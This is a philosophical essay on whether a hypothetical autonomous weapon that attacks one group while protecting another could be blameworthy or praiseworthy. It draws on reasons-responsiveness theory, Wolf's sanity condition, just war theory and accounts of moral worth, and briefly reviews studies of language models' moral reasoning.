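Fischer and Ravizza gave the most influential account of this capacity in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They consider the mechanism that actually produced an action, such as ordinary deliberation, and ask how it would work if the circumstances changed and there were good enough reason to do something else. Separately, they require the mechanism to be the agent's own, a condition that concerns the agent's history.

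*Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains that requiring an agent always to recognise a good reason not to do something, and to act on that reason, would excuse a weak-willed shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and could resist the temptation but steals anyway. Requiring only one possible situation in which he would recognise a good reason and act on it is too lenient, because this would include a shoplifter who would stop only if a teenager happened to be reading a certain novel in the café next door.

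Fischer and Ravizza's compromise, which they call moderate reasons-responsiveness, treats recognising reasons and acting on them differently:

- The mechanism must be regularly receptive to reasons. There must be a range of possible situations in which the agent would recognise good reason to do otherwise. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
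- The mechanism must be weakly reactive to reasons. There must be at least one possible situation in which the agent would recognise good reason to do otherwise and would do otherwise for that reason.

Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, use the example of someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket to illustrate why an agent's recognition of reasons must follow a pattern. Suppose she would have recognised a price of $5 million as a good reason not to buy the ticket, but not a price of $6 million. Unless she could explain this, she doesn't grasp how prices count against buying things. Fischer and Ravizza suggest imagining an interviewer who knows the agent's beliefs and values and asks her about many hypothetical cases. The interviewer should be able to understand the pattern in her answers, and the pattern should have some basis in reality.

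They require so little reactivity because they think it is "all of a piece". In their view, a mechanism that can act on one good reason to do otherwise can act on any of them.

Version 1 of the robot cannot recognise reasons not to attack, because its fixed targeting rules make no exceptions. Version 2 may have learned to wait when a policeman is watching, but it is doubtful that it recognises any reasons, because it makes no judgements about what counts as one.

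### Twelve reasons to hold back

In an invented example, Version 3 comes across a member of group A on twelve occasions, and each time there is good reason to leave the person alone.

| Kind of reason | The four situations | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Military | An attack would reveal its position; its battery is too low to get home; the target is a decoy; its commander has told it to wait | Holds back every time |
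| Moral, concerning group B | A child from group B is in the way; the target is a doctor going to treat wounded people from group B; an attack would bring reprisals on a group B village; the robot has promised a group B family not to fight outside their house | Holds back every time |
| Moral, concerning group A | The target is unarmed; has surrendered; is badly wounded; is fourteen years old | Attacks every time |

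The robot seems to pass Fischer and Ravizza's test. It holds back eight times, and weak reactivity requires it to hold back only once. Four of the reasons it acts on are moral. The pattern is also easy to understand, since an interviewer who knew that the robot valued group B and despised group A could predict what it would do on all twelve occasions. If it does pass, it had the kind of control over its attack in the square that Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires.

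Someone might object that the robot wants group B to be safe but isn't responding to moral reasons about group B, just as a wolf can be careful not to step on its cubs without recognising any moral reasons. The promise is the best test of this objection. Suppose the family has moved away, nobody else knows about the promise, and fighting outside the empty house would make group B slightly safer. A robot that only wanted group B to be safe would fight there. If the robot held back instead and told the interviewer that it had given its word, it would be hard to deny that it recognised at least one moral reason.

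Even if the robot recognises moral reasons concerning group B, the reasons it ignores are the ones its victims would give. A test that it passes so easily may therefore be incomplete.

### Being blind to one group's pain

Todd and Tognazzini raise this problem with a man called Tony, who slaps you across the face. He can recognise anybody else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably can't recognise yours. They think it would be unfair to blame him for the slap when he couldn't have recognised the reason against it. But his mechanism still seems to be moderately reasons-responsive, because Fischer and Ravizza don't require anyone to recognise every reason.

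Fischer and Ravizza could reply that such an odd blind spot makes the pattern of Tony's recognition incomprehensible. But then he wouldn't be responsible for anything he does from this mechanism, not even for slapping Jessica, though he knows that her pain is a reason not to. Similarly, suppose the robot knocks over a woman from group B to save itself a few seconds, knowing that it shouldn't. If its blindness to group A made it fail the test altogether, it would have an excuse for hurting her too.

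Todd and Tognazzini consider three ways to repair the account. One is to claim that receptivity is also all-or-nothing, so that anyone who can recognise some moral reasons can recognise them all. They find this implausible, since people surely can have blind spots.

A more modest proposal is that anyone who can recognise one reason of a certain type can recognise others of the same type. If a friend admits that he shouldn't have broken a promise to Jim, but claims he can't see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, we would suspect him of being stubborn. On this proposal, a robot that understands why it should leave a wounded child from group B alone must be able to understand the same thing about a wounded child from group A. This is plausible if the robot has a general idea of why pain matters and applies it to group B, but much less plausible if its designer gave it a separate list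 of things to avoid doing to group B, because the list wouldn't help it think about anyone else. In any case, Todd and Tognazzini don't think the proposal solves the problem, because someone could be unable to recognise a whole type of reason, such as every reason to do with pain.

They prefer a third repair, which also requires the agent to be able to recognise the actual reason against what it did. There must be some possible situation in which the same mechanism operates, the same reason is present and the agent recognises it. Responsibility can then differ from one action to another. The robot would be responsible for knocking over the woman from group B, but not for breaking the man's arm if it could never have recognised his harmlessness as a reason not to attack.

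The robot hit the man because it wanted to hurt him, whereas Tony only wanted to amuse a friend. Todd and Tognazzini gave Tony that motive because they realised that some readers would blame him if he acted on a wicked reason. Anyone who thinks that acting on a wicked reason is enough for responsibility can therefore accept what Todd and Tognazzini say about Tony and still blame the robot.

### Degrees of responsiveness

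Passing the test may not settle how much blame the robot deserves. In *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, Coates and Swenson (2012) compare two friends who each promise to collect you from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia is depressed and couldn't face getting off the couch. Thomas wanted to watch a film he had seen many times. Both would have left home to escape a fire or collect a million dollars, so both are weakly reactive to reasons, but Marcia seems less to blame. Coates and Swenson think that how reactive someone is depends on how much circumstances would have to change before they acted on a good reason to do otherwise.

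If the robot would have left the man alone had he been carrying a baby, a small change in the situation would have stopped it, so it had a good deal of control. If it would have stopped only to avoid its own destruction, it had much less. Version 3 could never lose its wish to fight, but the eight times it held back show that the wish doesn't always determine what it does. On Fischer and Ravizza's view, they also show that it could have held back in the square for the man's sake.

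That inference is easy to doubt, particularly when the agent is a machine. An engineer could connect the battery gauge to a switch that stops the robot's arms without involving its reasoning about whom to attack. Holding back because of a low battery would then be no evidence that the robot could hold back out of mercy. Michael McKenna has suggested requiring the agent to act on a good reason in more than one situation, though in fewer than regular receptivity would require. This would help only if the same mechanism produced the robot's behaviour in those situations.

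### JoJo

Susan Wolf imagined a man, JoJo, who resembles Version 3 in many ways. His father, a sadistic dictator, gave his son a special education and let the boy watch him at work. JoJo came to admire his father and now sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers that he does.

JoJo satisfies the structural accounts because he acts on desires that he reflects on and approves of. But Wolf doubts that he is responsible, and in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility* (1987) she adds a condition of sanity to those accounts. Faraci and Shoemaker explain in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility* (2010) that Wolf means something broader than the absence of mental illness. To be sane in her sense, JoJo would need "the ability to know the difference between right and wrong".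 He lacks this ability because his upbringing gave him mistaken values that he couldn't help having.

Everyone grows up with some values they couldn't help having. Wolf thinks this excuses people only if those values are mistaken in a way that leaves them unable to see what really matters. So her theory doesn't excuse a robot just because somebody designed it, but it gives Version 3 an excuse if its values prevent it from recognising that hurting harmless people is wrong. For much the same reason, Wolf thinks some slaveholders and Nazis were not fully responsible.

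Faraci and Shoemaker found it hard to persuade their students to excuse JoJo, because the students didn't believe anyone could fail to see that torture is wrong. They then ran a survey at Bowling Green State University. Some students read about a cruel dictator, with no mention of his childhood. Others read a version of Wolf's story in which JoJo grows up in a country entirely cut off from the outside world. Each student rated how blameworthy the man was from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "somewhat blameworthy". The first dictator averaged 5.8 and the isolated JoJo 4.77, a statistically significant difference.

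So people blamed JoJo less because of his upbringing but still thought he deserved a fair amount of blame. This doesn't refute Wolf's theory, because some students may have assumed that he could have worked out that torture was wrong, since neither story said otherwise.

The robot is a clearer case for Wolf than JoJo is, because we can specify that its design prevents it from seeing group A's interests as reasons. If we don't specify this, its experience matters. In another version of the survey, JoJo spends a year in a country whose leaders treat people with respect before he goes home and behaves like his father. If Version 3 had spent a year living with group A, someone might say that it had every chance to learn that they mattered. That would be a good reply only if the robot could learn this from experience.

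### Not seeing and not caring

We can't tell from the robot's behaviour on the twelve occasions whether it failed to see the reasons concerning group A or saw them and didn't care. It might be unable to see why a boy's age should count against hitting him, or it might think his age is a good reason to leave him alone and hit him anyway because it enjoys fighting.

An interviewer could try to tell these robots apart by describing a wounded fourteen-year-old without saying which group he belongs to. Both might say that nobody should hurt him. The interviewer would then reveal that he is in group A. If a robot replied that his wound no longer gave anyone a reason to spare him, this would suggest that it couldn't recognise the reason. If it replied that the wound still mattered but that it wanted to hit him, this would suggest that it didn't care. If a robot told bystanders that the boy had been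 armed, this wouldn't show which kind of robot it was, because it might know that people object to such attacks without seeing any merit in their objections.

On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the robot that doesn't care is an easy case. It recognises the actual reason against hitting the boy and can act on reasons, like the weak-willed shoplifter, though its attitude is worse. The robot that can't see the reason is the difficult case.

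For the same reason, philosophers have long disagreed about whether psychopaths are morally responsible. Psychopaths often know which acts other people call wrong, but they show little guilt or concern for their victims. Neil Levy argues that they are not to blame, because they can't properly distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention, such as talking in class without permission. The evidence that they can't is mixed. James Blair reported in the 1990s that psychopathic offenders drew this distinction poorly. But in a 2012 study, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told prisoners how many of the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked them to pick those out. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores did about as well as the others.

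Even if some psychopaths can't see moral reasons, Talbert thinks they can still be blameworthy, as he thinks Beth can be. A man who tortures someone for fun has judged that the victim's agony is no reason to stop.

*Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that psychopathy shows that at least two systems underlie receptivity to reasons, and that reactivity also divides in two. If so, an agent could respond well to one kind of reason and badly to another, and its success with military reasons would tell us little about how it responds to moral ones. The same separation would be easy to build into a robot.

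Some philosophers, known as internalists, hold that anyone who sincerely judges that there is a reason to do something has at least a slight motivation to do it. On this view, a robot that calmly agreed that the boy's wound mattered but didn't hesitate at all would only be repeating other people's opinion. The robot that enjoys fighting might still count as recognising reasons not to attack if it felt some reluctance, even if its wish to fight always outweighed that reluctance.

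Altehenger and colleagues avoid the problem by basing blame on the agent's quality of will, meaning the good will, ill will or lack of either that an action expresses. Their example is Travis, a taxi driver who cares only about profit. He finds a man lying in a narrow lane, realises that stopping would take time and drives over him. Altehenger and colleagues regard Travis's indifference to moral considerations as grounds for blaming him. They defend blame only in Watson's attributability sense, so they leave open whether someone like Travis would also deserve punishment.

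On this view, both robots are blameworthy as long as hitting the boy expresses ill will or a lack of concern. On Wolf's view, only the robot that can see the reason is blameworthy. The robot that can't see it also differs from a typical psychopath, because it understands why a wound matters when the wounded person belongs to group B. In that respect it is more like a bigot, and people usually blame bigots, probably because they think a bigot could extend his concern to other people if he tried. The same is true of the robot if only its contempt stops it. But if its designer made it unable to apply what it knows to group A, the case for an excuse is much stronger.

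### Acting for the right reasons

All of this assumes that a robot could respond to moral reasons. In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that no foreseeable machine could. They imagined a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, and then fights in a just war without breaking any of its rules. He acts as a good soldier would, but for terrible reasons. They thought that an autonomous weapon, even one that never made a mistake, could likewise do the right thing but never for the right reasons.

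Some philosophers think that acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, while others think it requires taking something to be a reason. Purves and colleagues doubted that machines could meet either requirement, and so doubted that machines could act for reasons. But according to the disposition and reward theories of desire, Version 2 wants to fight, and Version 3 is defined as taking things to be reasons. Their argument is therefore grounds for doubting that anyone could build Version 3, but it doesn't show that Version 3 would not be responsible.

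If machines can't act for reasons at all, the robot can't have hit the man for a bad reason, just as it couldn't have spared him for a good one. The racist soldier can deserve contempt because he acts for reasons, but the robot would have nothing like his hatred to condemn.

Gudmunsen answers such arguments with what he calls the Moral Decision Machine, which responds to moral reasons as competently as people do, but only by deferring to somebody else's moral judgement. The fighting robot, for example, might describe each situation to a wise adviser over the radio and do what she recommends. If she said a surrendering man must not be hurt, the robot would leave him alone, and if his surrender turned out to be a trick, her advice would change. The robot would therefore pass a behavioural test of responsiveness on all twelve occasions.

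Gudmunsen does not think such a machine would be responsible. Someone who gives up a cruel hobby only because a friend tells him it is wrong, without seeing why, does the right thing but deserves less credit than his friend. The robot with the adviser is in a similar position, and if she gave it cruel advice, we would blame her first.

A robot that starts by deferring to an adviser's moral judgement might still become responsible for what it does. Children also begin by relying on their parents' moral judgement, and they can later become responsible. Perhaps this happens when they can explain why a rule makes sense, apply it to cases their parents never mentioned and sometimes decide that their parents were wrong. A robot that learned from its adviser in this way would no longer simply be deferring to her. Gudmunsen worries that artificial agents generally can't be autonomous and respond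 to moral reasons at the same time. The more a designer does to make a robot respond correctly, the less the robot's judgement is its own. But if the designer leaves it to form its own values, it may not come to care about moral reasons.

The adviser could also make the fighting robot more blameworthy. Suppose she tells Version 4 that the man is harmless and explains why it shouldn't hurt him. If it understands her and breaks his arm anyway, it would no longer have the excuse that nobody had pointed out the reason.

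### Whether moral reasons require consciousness

Carissa Véliz argued against moral machines in 2021 by comparing algorithms to "moral zombies", beings that behave like moral agents but feel nothing. She thought an agent must be able to feel to understand what it is to cause pain or pleasure, and to have any reason to care about it. Kenneth Einar Himma had argued in 2009 that even ordinary agency requires consciousness, because an agent acts on mental states such as intentions.

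On Véliz's view, the robot may predict exactly what its blow will do to the man's arm without understanding why this is bad. This is partly right, because people who have broken a bone do seem to understand broken bones better. But a person born unable to feel physical pain can still learn that breaking someone's arm is wrong. Véliz could reply that this person has suffered in other ways. The claim would then have to be that understanding why an injury is bad requires some experience of things going badly, which is harder to test.

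Gudmunsen replies that people competently judge who is a moral agent without knowing who is conscious. He considers two objections. The first is that we do know that other people are conscious. The second is that a concept can have conditions that are hard to check, as people could recognise gold long before anyone knew about atomic numbers. He responds by restricting his argument to non-humans. Nobody knows which animals are conscious, and for some there may be no definite answer, yet we still seem able to judge whether they are moral agents. This deals with the first objection but less well with the second, because we might recognise moral agents by signs that usually accompany consciousness, and a robot might show those signs without being conscious.

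Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, also denies that moral agency requires consciousness, meaning subjective experience. She imagines TJ, an alien who speaks English and gets on with people but whose inner workings are a mystery, and asks whether learning that TJ's brain was made of gummy worms should change our view of TJ as a moral agent. She still thinks consciousness matters in other ways, because an agent without it couldn't play certain roles in the moral community.

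Organisations provide another reply. Suppose a drug company learns that one of its medicines damages children's kidneys and withdraws it. Hardly anyone thinks the company feels anything, but many people would praise it for withdrawing the drug and would have blamed it for continuing to sell the drug. According to List, Kendy Hess argues that companies act from their own reasons-responsive mechanisms and are morally responsible for what they do.

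A critic can object that a company gets its understanding from its employees, who are conscious. If they were all zombies, it would be much less obvious that the company deserved blame. So organisations show that a responsible agent need not itself be conscious, but they don't show that responsibility is possible without any consciousness. The robot has nobody to supply this understanding, unless its designer or an adviser counts.

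### Free will without responsibility

The robot might also have free will and still lack the moral understanding that responsibility requires. In List's view, an agent has free will if it acts on goals and beliefs, can choose between alternatives and has causal control over what it does. He takes causal control to require that the agent's intention makes the difference to its action. Version 2 seems to have this control. Without the intention to hurt the man, it would not have hit him, and with the same intention in slightly different circumstances, it would still have hit somebody.

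List argues that a program could choose between alternatives even if its code and inputs determine what it does next, because we can describe the same machine at different levels. A complete description of its circuits may leave only one possible next step, but a description of its goals and beliefs omits most of that detail and is compatible with more than one choice. He thinks the level of goals and beliefs is the relevant one for free will, in machines as in people. He wouldn't credit a chess computer or a thermostat with free will, though, because we can explain what they do without mentioning choices. We can explain what Version 1 does in the same way, so it wouldn't have free will on his account either.

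List argues that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral cognition as well as free will in this sense. He thinks that great apes probably have free will but largely lack this capacity. Version 2 would be in much the same position, because it can choose whether to approach the man from the left or the right but can't consider whether it should hurt him. List also thinks that free will doesn't require consciousness, since a being that felt nothing could still make choices.

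Semler distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can be responsible for their actions. If Version 2 were only the first kind of agent, its attack on the man would be morally wrong, unlike a branch falling on him, but Version 2 would not be to blame.

### Moral reasoning in current models

No existing robot is like Version 3, but researchers have tested how well language models pick out moral reasons. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Daniel Kilov and colleagues compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers on how well they identified the morally relevant features of a case, weighed them and noticed what information was missing. The models generally did better than the ordinary people on standard moral vignettes. But when the researchers wrote new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several of the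 models did significantly worse than the ordinary people.

The harder cases are more like the one in the square, where nobody points out that the man is unarmed. The robot has to notice this among the trams, the shopping bags and everything else in view. A model that does well only when someone has already picked out the relevant facts may be relying on its familiarity with that kind of exam question.

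Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder also found in 2025 that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to questions about moral dilemmas, so rewording a question could reverse the advice. People didn't show this bias. The wording of a question is not a reason for or against doing anything, so a model whose advice depends on it resembles the concert-goer who sees that $5 million is too much for a ticket but not that $6 million is. An interviewer who got such answers would doubt that the model was regularly receptive to moral reasons.

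These experiments tested models available by early 2025, and later models may well do better. Semler, writing about systems from the same period, concluded that they had only minimal moral competence and were not really responsive to moral reasons. Better scores would weaken the case for this conclusion but wouldn't refute it by themselves. A model could give excellent answers about all twelve of the robot's situations, yet those answers might have no effect on whom it hit if it controlled the robot's arms.

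## Blame for the attack and praise for the protection

Breaking the arm of the man in the square was wrong, even if the robot could not have recognised any reason to leave him alone. He was harmless and had a right not to be hurt. But an act can be wrong without anyone deserving blame for it. A nurse who injects a patient with poison because a pharmacist mislabelled the bottle has done something terrible, but she may be blameless.

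Someone can also do the right thing without deserving praise. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly describes two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because her accountant recommended it. The donors don't deserve equal praise, even though their gifts are equally good. Arpaly uses "moral worth" for the praise or blame someone deserves for an action.

People who argue about military robots often disagree about how the wrongness of an attack relates to responsibility for it. Robert Sparrow thinks it is wrong to wage war with weapons whose killings nobody can fairly be held responsible for. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that responsibility is not the crucial question and that using such weapons can be permissible.

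### Who is in group A

Whether it is wrong to attack members of group A depends on who they are. We can imagine three possibilities while keeping the robot the same.

- **Aggressors:** Group A is an armed gang that is setting fire to group B's houses with people inside.
- **Enemy soldiers:** Group A and group B are the armies of two countries at war.
- **An ethnic group:** The members of group A share an ancestry, and most of them have never hurt anyone.

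If the robot breaks the arm of a gang member who is about to set fire to an occupied house, and nothing gentler would have stopped him, most people would think the attack permissible. Jeff McMahan's explanation is that the man is liable to defensive harm, which means he has lost his right not to suffer the force needed to stop him because he is responsible for a threat of unjust harm to others. The robot would also attack a man who left the gang last year and is now at home in bed, but that man is not liable, because liability depends on what each person has done.

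The case of the soldiers is more controversial. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer defended the moral equality of combatants, the doctrine that soldiers on both sides have the same right to kill each other, even if only one side has a just cause. They must still follow the rules of war, such as the rule against killing prisoners. Walzer thought that opposing soldiers are dangerous to each other, and that ordinary soldiers are not to blame for their leaders' decision to go to war. If he is right, whether the robot may attack an enemy soldier does not depend on which country started the war.

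McMahan disagrees. A murderer who shoots a policeman trying to stop him can't claim self-defence just because the policeman was dangerous to him. Similarly, McMahan thinks that soldiers who defend their country against an unjust invasion have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed. So if group A invaded group B's country without good reason, A's soldiers may be liable to attack, but if B is the invader, the robot wrongs the soldiers it attacks. In *The Moral Equality of Combatants*, Barry and Christie take a middle position, that soldiers on opposite sides are only sometimes moral equals.

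Even on Walzer's view, some of the robot's attacks on enemy soldiers would be wrong, because it attacks members of group A who have surrendered or are badly wounded, as it did in the twelve situations described earlier. A permissible attack would become wrong as soon as the soldier surrendered.

If group A is an ethnic group, the attack is wrong on all these views. The principle of distinction in the laws of war forbids combatants to "make civilians the object of attack". Critics of autonomous weapons say the weapons can't reliably tell civilians from legitimate targets, although *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the critics misunderstand the principle. The fighting robot has a different fault, because it might identify every civilian correctly and attack them anyway.

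### Whether robots can be the equals of soldiers

Walzer's doctrine is about human soldiers, and it may not cover robots. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, argue that it doesn't:

1. People normally have a right that nobody attack them.
2. By enlisting, soldiers in effect give up part of this right to enemy soldiers who follow the rules, and enemy soldiers do the same for them.
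3. Someone can give up a right in this way only to an agent who is capable of having duties.
4. To have duties, an agent must understand the value of human life.
5. Robots can't understand this.
6. So soldiers have not given robots permission to attack them, and an enemy officer can't pass his own permission on to a robot.

They compare the officer to an accountant. A client who lets an accountant see her financial records hasn't agreed to let him send them to another firm.

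They defend the fifth step by arguing that people understand the value of other lives by starting from their own. We know we will die, and we care about projects we have chosen and worked for, so we can appreciate what death would take from somebody else. They think a robot is even less able to do this than a sociopath, who at least values his own life. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, is much more favourable to military robots, but he also thinks some parts of morality are open only to robots that can set goals and care about achieving them.

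Skerker and colleagues argue that a robot could have a better record of following the rules of war than human soldiers without understanding morality at all. They are answering the objection that a robot would have to understand the value of life to follow those rules. Soldiers break the rules for several reasons, such as mistaking a camera for a gun or being too tired to stop in time, and a robot might make fewer of these mistakes.

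The fifth step is the easiest to doubt. Skerker and colleagues don't find it credible that a robot could value its own existence, partly because they doubt that a robot could feel anything. If Version 4 cared about its projects and dreaded losing them, their argument would not clearly exclude it. The argument would still exclude a robot that couldn't see any value in the lives of group A, since they also deny that soldiers give up rights to sadistic killers.

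They want to explain why the idea of being killed by a robot horrifies so many people, though one of the three does not find it worse than being killed by a terrorist. They don't claim to have proved that soldiers are moral equals.

If their argument works, an enemy soldier whose arm the robot breaks has a complaint against the officer who deployed it. That is an extra reason the attack is wrong, but it doesn't make the robot blameworthy. The argument doesn't seem to help the arsonist. On McMahan's view, the arsonist lost his right through his own conduct, not through an arrangement with other soldiers, and the fact that dogs can't have duties wouldn't mean that a guard dog wronged him by stopping him.

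### Credit for a justified attack

The robot would attack in all three cases. When its victim is an arsonist, the attack is permissible and perhaps admirable, but the robot may not deserve credit for it.

Kant described a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Arpaly thinks it is an accident that the grocer does the right thing, and that it would still be an accident if the pursuit of profit always led to fair prices. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* because he enjoys scandal. The novel is great, but the scandal that attracts him has nothing to do with what makes it great. On her view, people deserve praise for doing the right thing only if they do it for the reasons that make it right. Markovits (2010) defends a very similar view in *Acting for the Right Reasons*.

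Hitting the arsonist is justified because he is about to burn people alive. If the robot hits him because he belongs to group A, it deserves no more credit than the grocer.

But the robot also wants to protect group B, which includes the people in the house. It may therefore have two motives, each strong enough to make it attack. In *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*, Fearnley (2022) discusses a politician who volunteers for a good cause both because she cares about it and because it will help her career. Fearnley thinks she deserves credit only if she cares enough that she would also volunteer in a range of other normal circumstances, including some in which it would harm her career. We could test the robot in the same way by having a member of group B set fire to the house. If the robot stopped him too, its wish to protect the people inside would be strong enough to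 make it act without its hatred of group A.

If the robot acted only from hatred, we might think badly of it even if it had done nothing wrong, as we do of a racist soldier who fights in a just war. Arpaly thinks ill will makes a wrong act more blameworthy. In her example, Jeanne hurts Joseph's feelings. She is to blame if she was venting after a long day and didn't care how he felt, but more to blame if she wanted him to suffer. By this standard, attacking a harmless man to hurt him is more blameworthy than knocking him over in a hurry.

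### Praise without alternatives

Susan Wolf thinks that someone must have been able to act otherwise to deserve blame, but not to deserve praise. She imagines two people on different beaches who each see a child struggling in the water and swim out to save him. One could have stayed on the beach. The other could not, perhaps because she understood so clearly that the child needed her and cared so much about doing right. It would be odd to praise her less for being unable to let a child drown. But if someone leaves the child in the water because he cannot do anything else, it seems unfair to blame him.

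Dana Nelkin thinks responsibility requires "the ability to recognize and act for good reasons", according to *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility, by Dana K. Nelkin* (2014), a review of her book. People who do the right thing for good reasons show that they have this ability, but people who act badly are responsible only if they had it and didn't use it, which means they could have acted better.

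The robot could therefore be praiseworthy for protecting group B and blameless for attacking group A. For this to be true, it would have to understand why a brick would be bad for the woman and step in front of the brick for that reason, but be unable to see why a blow would be bad for the man.

Many people will find this verdict too generous, since a human with the same attitudes would seem like a fanatic. They could point to Frankfurt's Jones, who seems to deserve blame for a terrible act even though Black had left him no alternative. Nelkin replies that Black never interferes, so Jones still has the ability to act well in the sense that matters. Whether or not this reply works for Jones, his case doesn't give us grounds to blame the robot, because the robot's own mind, rather than somebody waiting to interfere, prevents it from acting well.

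Arpaly and Talbert resist the verdict more directly, because they think ill will can be enough for blame. On a historical account, the robot might instead deserve no credit for the protection, just as Mele was inclined to give none to Mike, the boy whom manipulators made kind overnight. Someone who agrees with Mele about Mike may also think the designer deserves the credit when the robot shields the woman.

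### Swapping the labels

Even on Wolf's and Nelkin's view, the robot deserves praise only if it shielded the woman for a good reason. Arpaly describes an extremist called Ron who does the right thing for a bad reason. He believes it is wrong to kill a fellow Jew but not wrong to kill people in general. He would like to kill Tamara but spares her because she is Jewish and he wants to do what is right. Arpaly thinks Ron deserves no praise, because Tamara's ethnicity is not what would make it wrong to kill her.

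The robot is like Ron if it stepped in front of the brick because the woman belongs to group B. An engineer could test this by swapping the two group labels in its memory, so that it mistook members of each group for members of the other. The woman would be the same person, and the brick would hurt her just as much. If the robot now shielded the man and broke the woman's arm, it would be hard to believe that it had ever cared about her.

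Arpaly applies a similar test to Steve, a teacher who hasn't missed a class in twenty-six years. His attendance doesn't reflect particularly well on him if he would have been just as conscientious about managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory, even though it seems to show that he is devoted to his students.

The engineer should change only what the robot believes about who belongs to which group. If he rewrote its values so that it wanted to protect group A, its behaviour afterwards would prove very little. If surgeons rewired a mother's brain to make her love a different child, that wouldn't mean she had never loved her own.

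Even a change of belief can mislead us. A father will take risks for his daughter that he wouldn't take for the girl next door. If he mistook the girl next door for his daughter, he might take those risks for her instead, but we wouldn't conclude that he doesn't love his daughter. So a robot that merely stopped protecting the woman after the swap might have cared about her in a partial way, as parents do. This is much harder to say about a robot that attacked her. A father who broke a girl's arm on learning that she wasn't his daughter would make us doubt that he had ever loved her.

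Markovits has a more general objection to judging people by what they would have done. She imagines a fanatical dog-lover who risks his life to save strangers, but who would have abandoned them if his dog had needed rescuing at the same time. She thinks this doesn't make the rescue less praiseworthy, because he did it for the right reasons. By the same reasoning, if the robot really was moved by the harm the brick would do to the woman, its behaviour after the swap doesn't make its protection of her less praiseworthy.

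Fearnley agrees about the dog-lover, but only because it would be very unusual for his dog and the strangers to need him at the same moment. She thinks what someone would do in normal circumstances does matter. An engineer swapping labels isn't normal, but a robot could easily mistake a woman from group B for a member of group A because she had borrowed a coat. If such a small mistake would turn the robot against her, its concern for her is fragile even if it is real. Sorensen (2014), in *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth*, also thinks what people would have done affects how much praise they deserve, but he gives more weight to what they actually did. On his view, the robot could still deserve some credit for stepping in front of a real brick.

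Markovits could still accept the swap as evidence of what originally moved the robot. If the robot attacked the woman after the swap, that would suggest it had been responding to her label all along. This wouldn't be conclusive, because the robot might have been responding to the danger she was in but only able to notice it when she had the right label.

Passing the test wouldn't guarantee that the robot deserved praise either, since it might have a bad reason for wanting the woman to be safe. Ali (2020), in *Manifestations of Virtue*, imagines Caligula telling a man a joke to make him laugh, but only because Caligula knows that laughing will hurt the man.

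The best evidence that the robot really cared about the woman would be its disobeying the new label. Suppose it has talked to her every day for a year. After the swap, it concludes that it ought to attack her and finds that it can't. Arpaly thinks something like this happens to Huckleberry Finn. He believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery, but he helps him anyway, because he has come, without realising it, to see Jim as a person. She thinks he deserves praise for this. The robot would deserve praise for the same reason, and we would have good grounds to think it had also cared about the woman when it stepped in front of the brick.

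### Guard dogs, child soldiers and indoctrinated adults

A guard dog protects its own household and attacks strangers, and it would have guarded another household just as fiercely if it had grown up there. It has a good deal of control over its behaviour, since it can wait, chase an intruder or stop when its owner calls. But Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, points out that we don't treat even highly intelligent animals, such as dogs and dolphins, as responsible. A dog lacks moral understanding. It may know that barking makes the postman leave, but it can't ask whether he deserves it. People who say "good dog" are showing affection or encouraging the dog to repeat what it did. Version 2 is in much the same position.

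A twelve-year-old soldier understands far more than a dog and probably knows that killing is usually wrong. He often has less control than an adult, because his commanders may threaten to kill him if he disobeys and children find it harder to restrain their impulses. His moral understanding is also incomplete. Skerker and colleagues think that moral maturity includes the ability to judge when other people's rights should limit the pursuit of one's own interests. Nobody threatened the robot in the square, so it doesn't have the child's excuse of coercion. Version 3's moral understanding might also be incomplete, but the child's will probably mature as he grows up.

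The law reflects this difference between children and adults. The International Criminal Court can't try anyone for something they did before they were eighteen. In 2021 it convicted Dominic Ongwen, whom the Lord's Resistance Army had abducted as a child in Uganda, of crimes he committed as an adult commander. The judges sentenced him to twenty-five years in prison and treated his abduction as a reason for a shorter sentence. Many people would similarly judge that a terrible childhood reduces an adult's moral blame without removing it.

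An adult who joins a militia after years of propaganda may have normal self-control, and perhaps nobody forced him to join. Propaganda most clearly weakens the knowledge condition. He may believe false stories, for example that unarmed men from group A are carrying bombs. He may also have learned to think that their suffering doesn't matter, which is closer to JoJo's problem. False stories give him a better excuse, because a decent person who believed them might also fight.

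If a designer filled the robot's memory with such stories, we could show it good evidence that the man in the square was harmless. If it then left him alone, its earlier attack would look like a mistake about the facts. If it looked for some other excuse to hit him, the stories probably weren't the main reason for the attack.

With people it can be hard to tell. Arpaly discusses Hans Miklas, a character in a Klaus Mann novel, who joins the Nazi party while it is still a fringe group. He hates corruption and wants social justice, but frustration and hatred also make him too ready to believe antisemitic propaganda. When the Nazis take power and corruption gets worse, he denounces them publicly, knowing it will destroy him. His reaction suggests he cared about justice from the start, though it doesn't make all his earlier beliefs innocent. Version 4 could also change its mind if it learned the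 truth about group A. If it understood that the man was harmless and why that mattered, and still chose to keep its wish to hurt him, it would have much less excuse than someone who had only ever heard propaganda.

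## What the designer and the commander are responsible for

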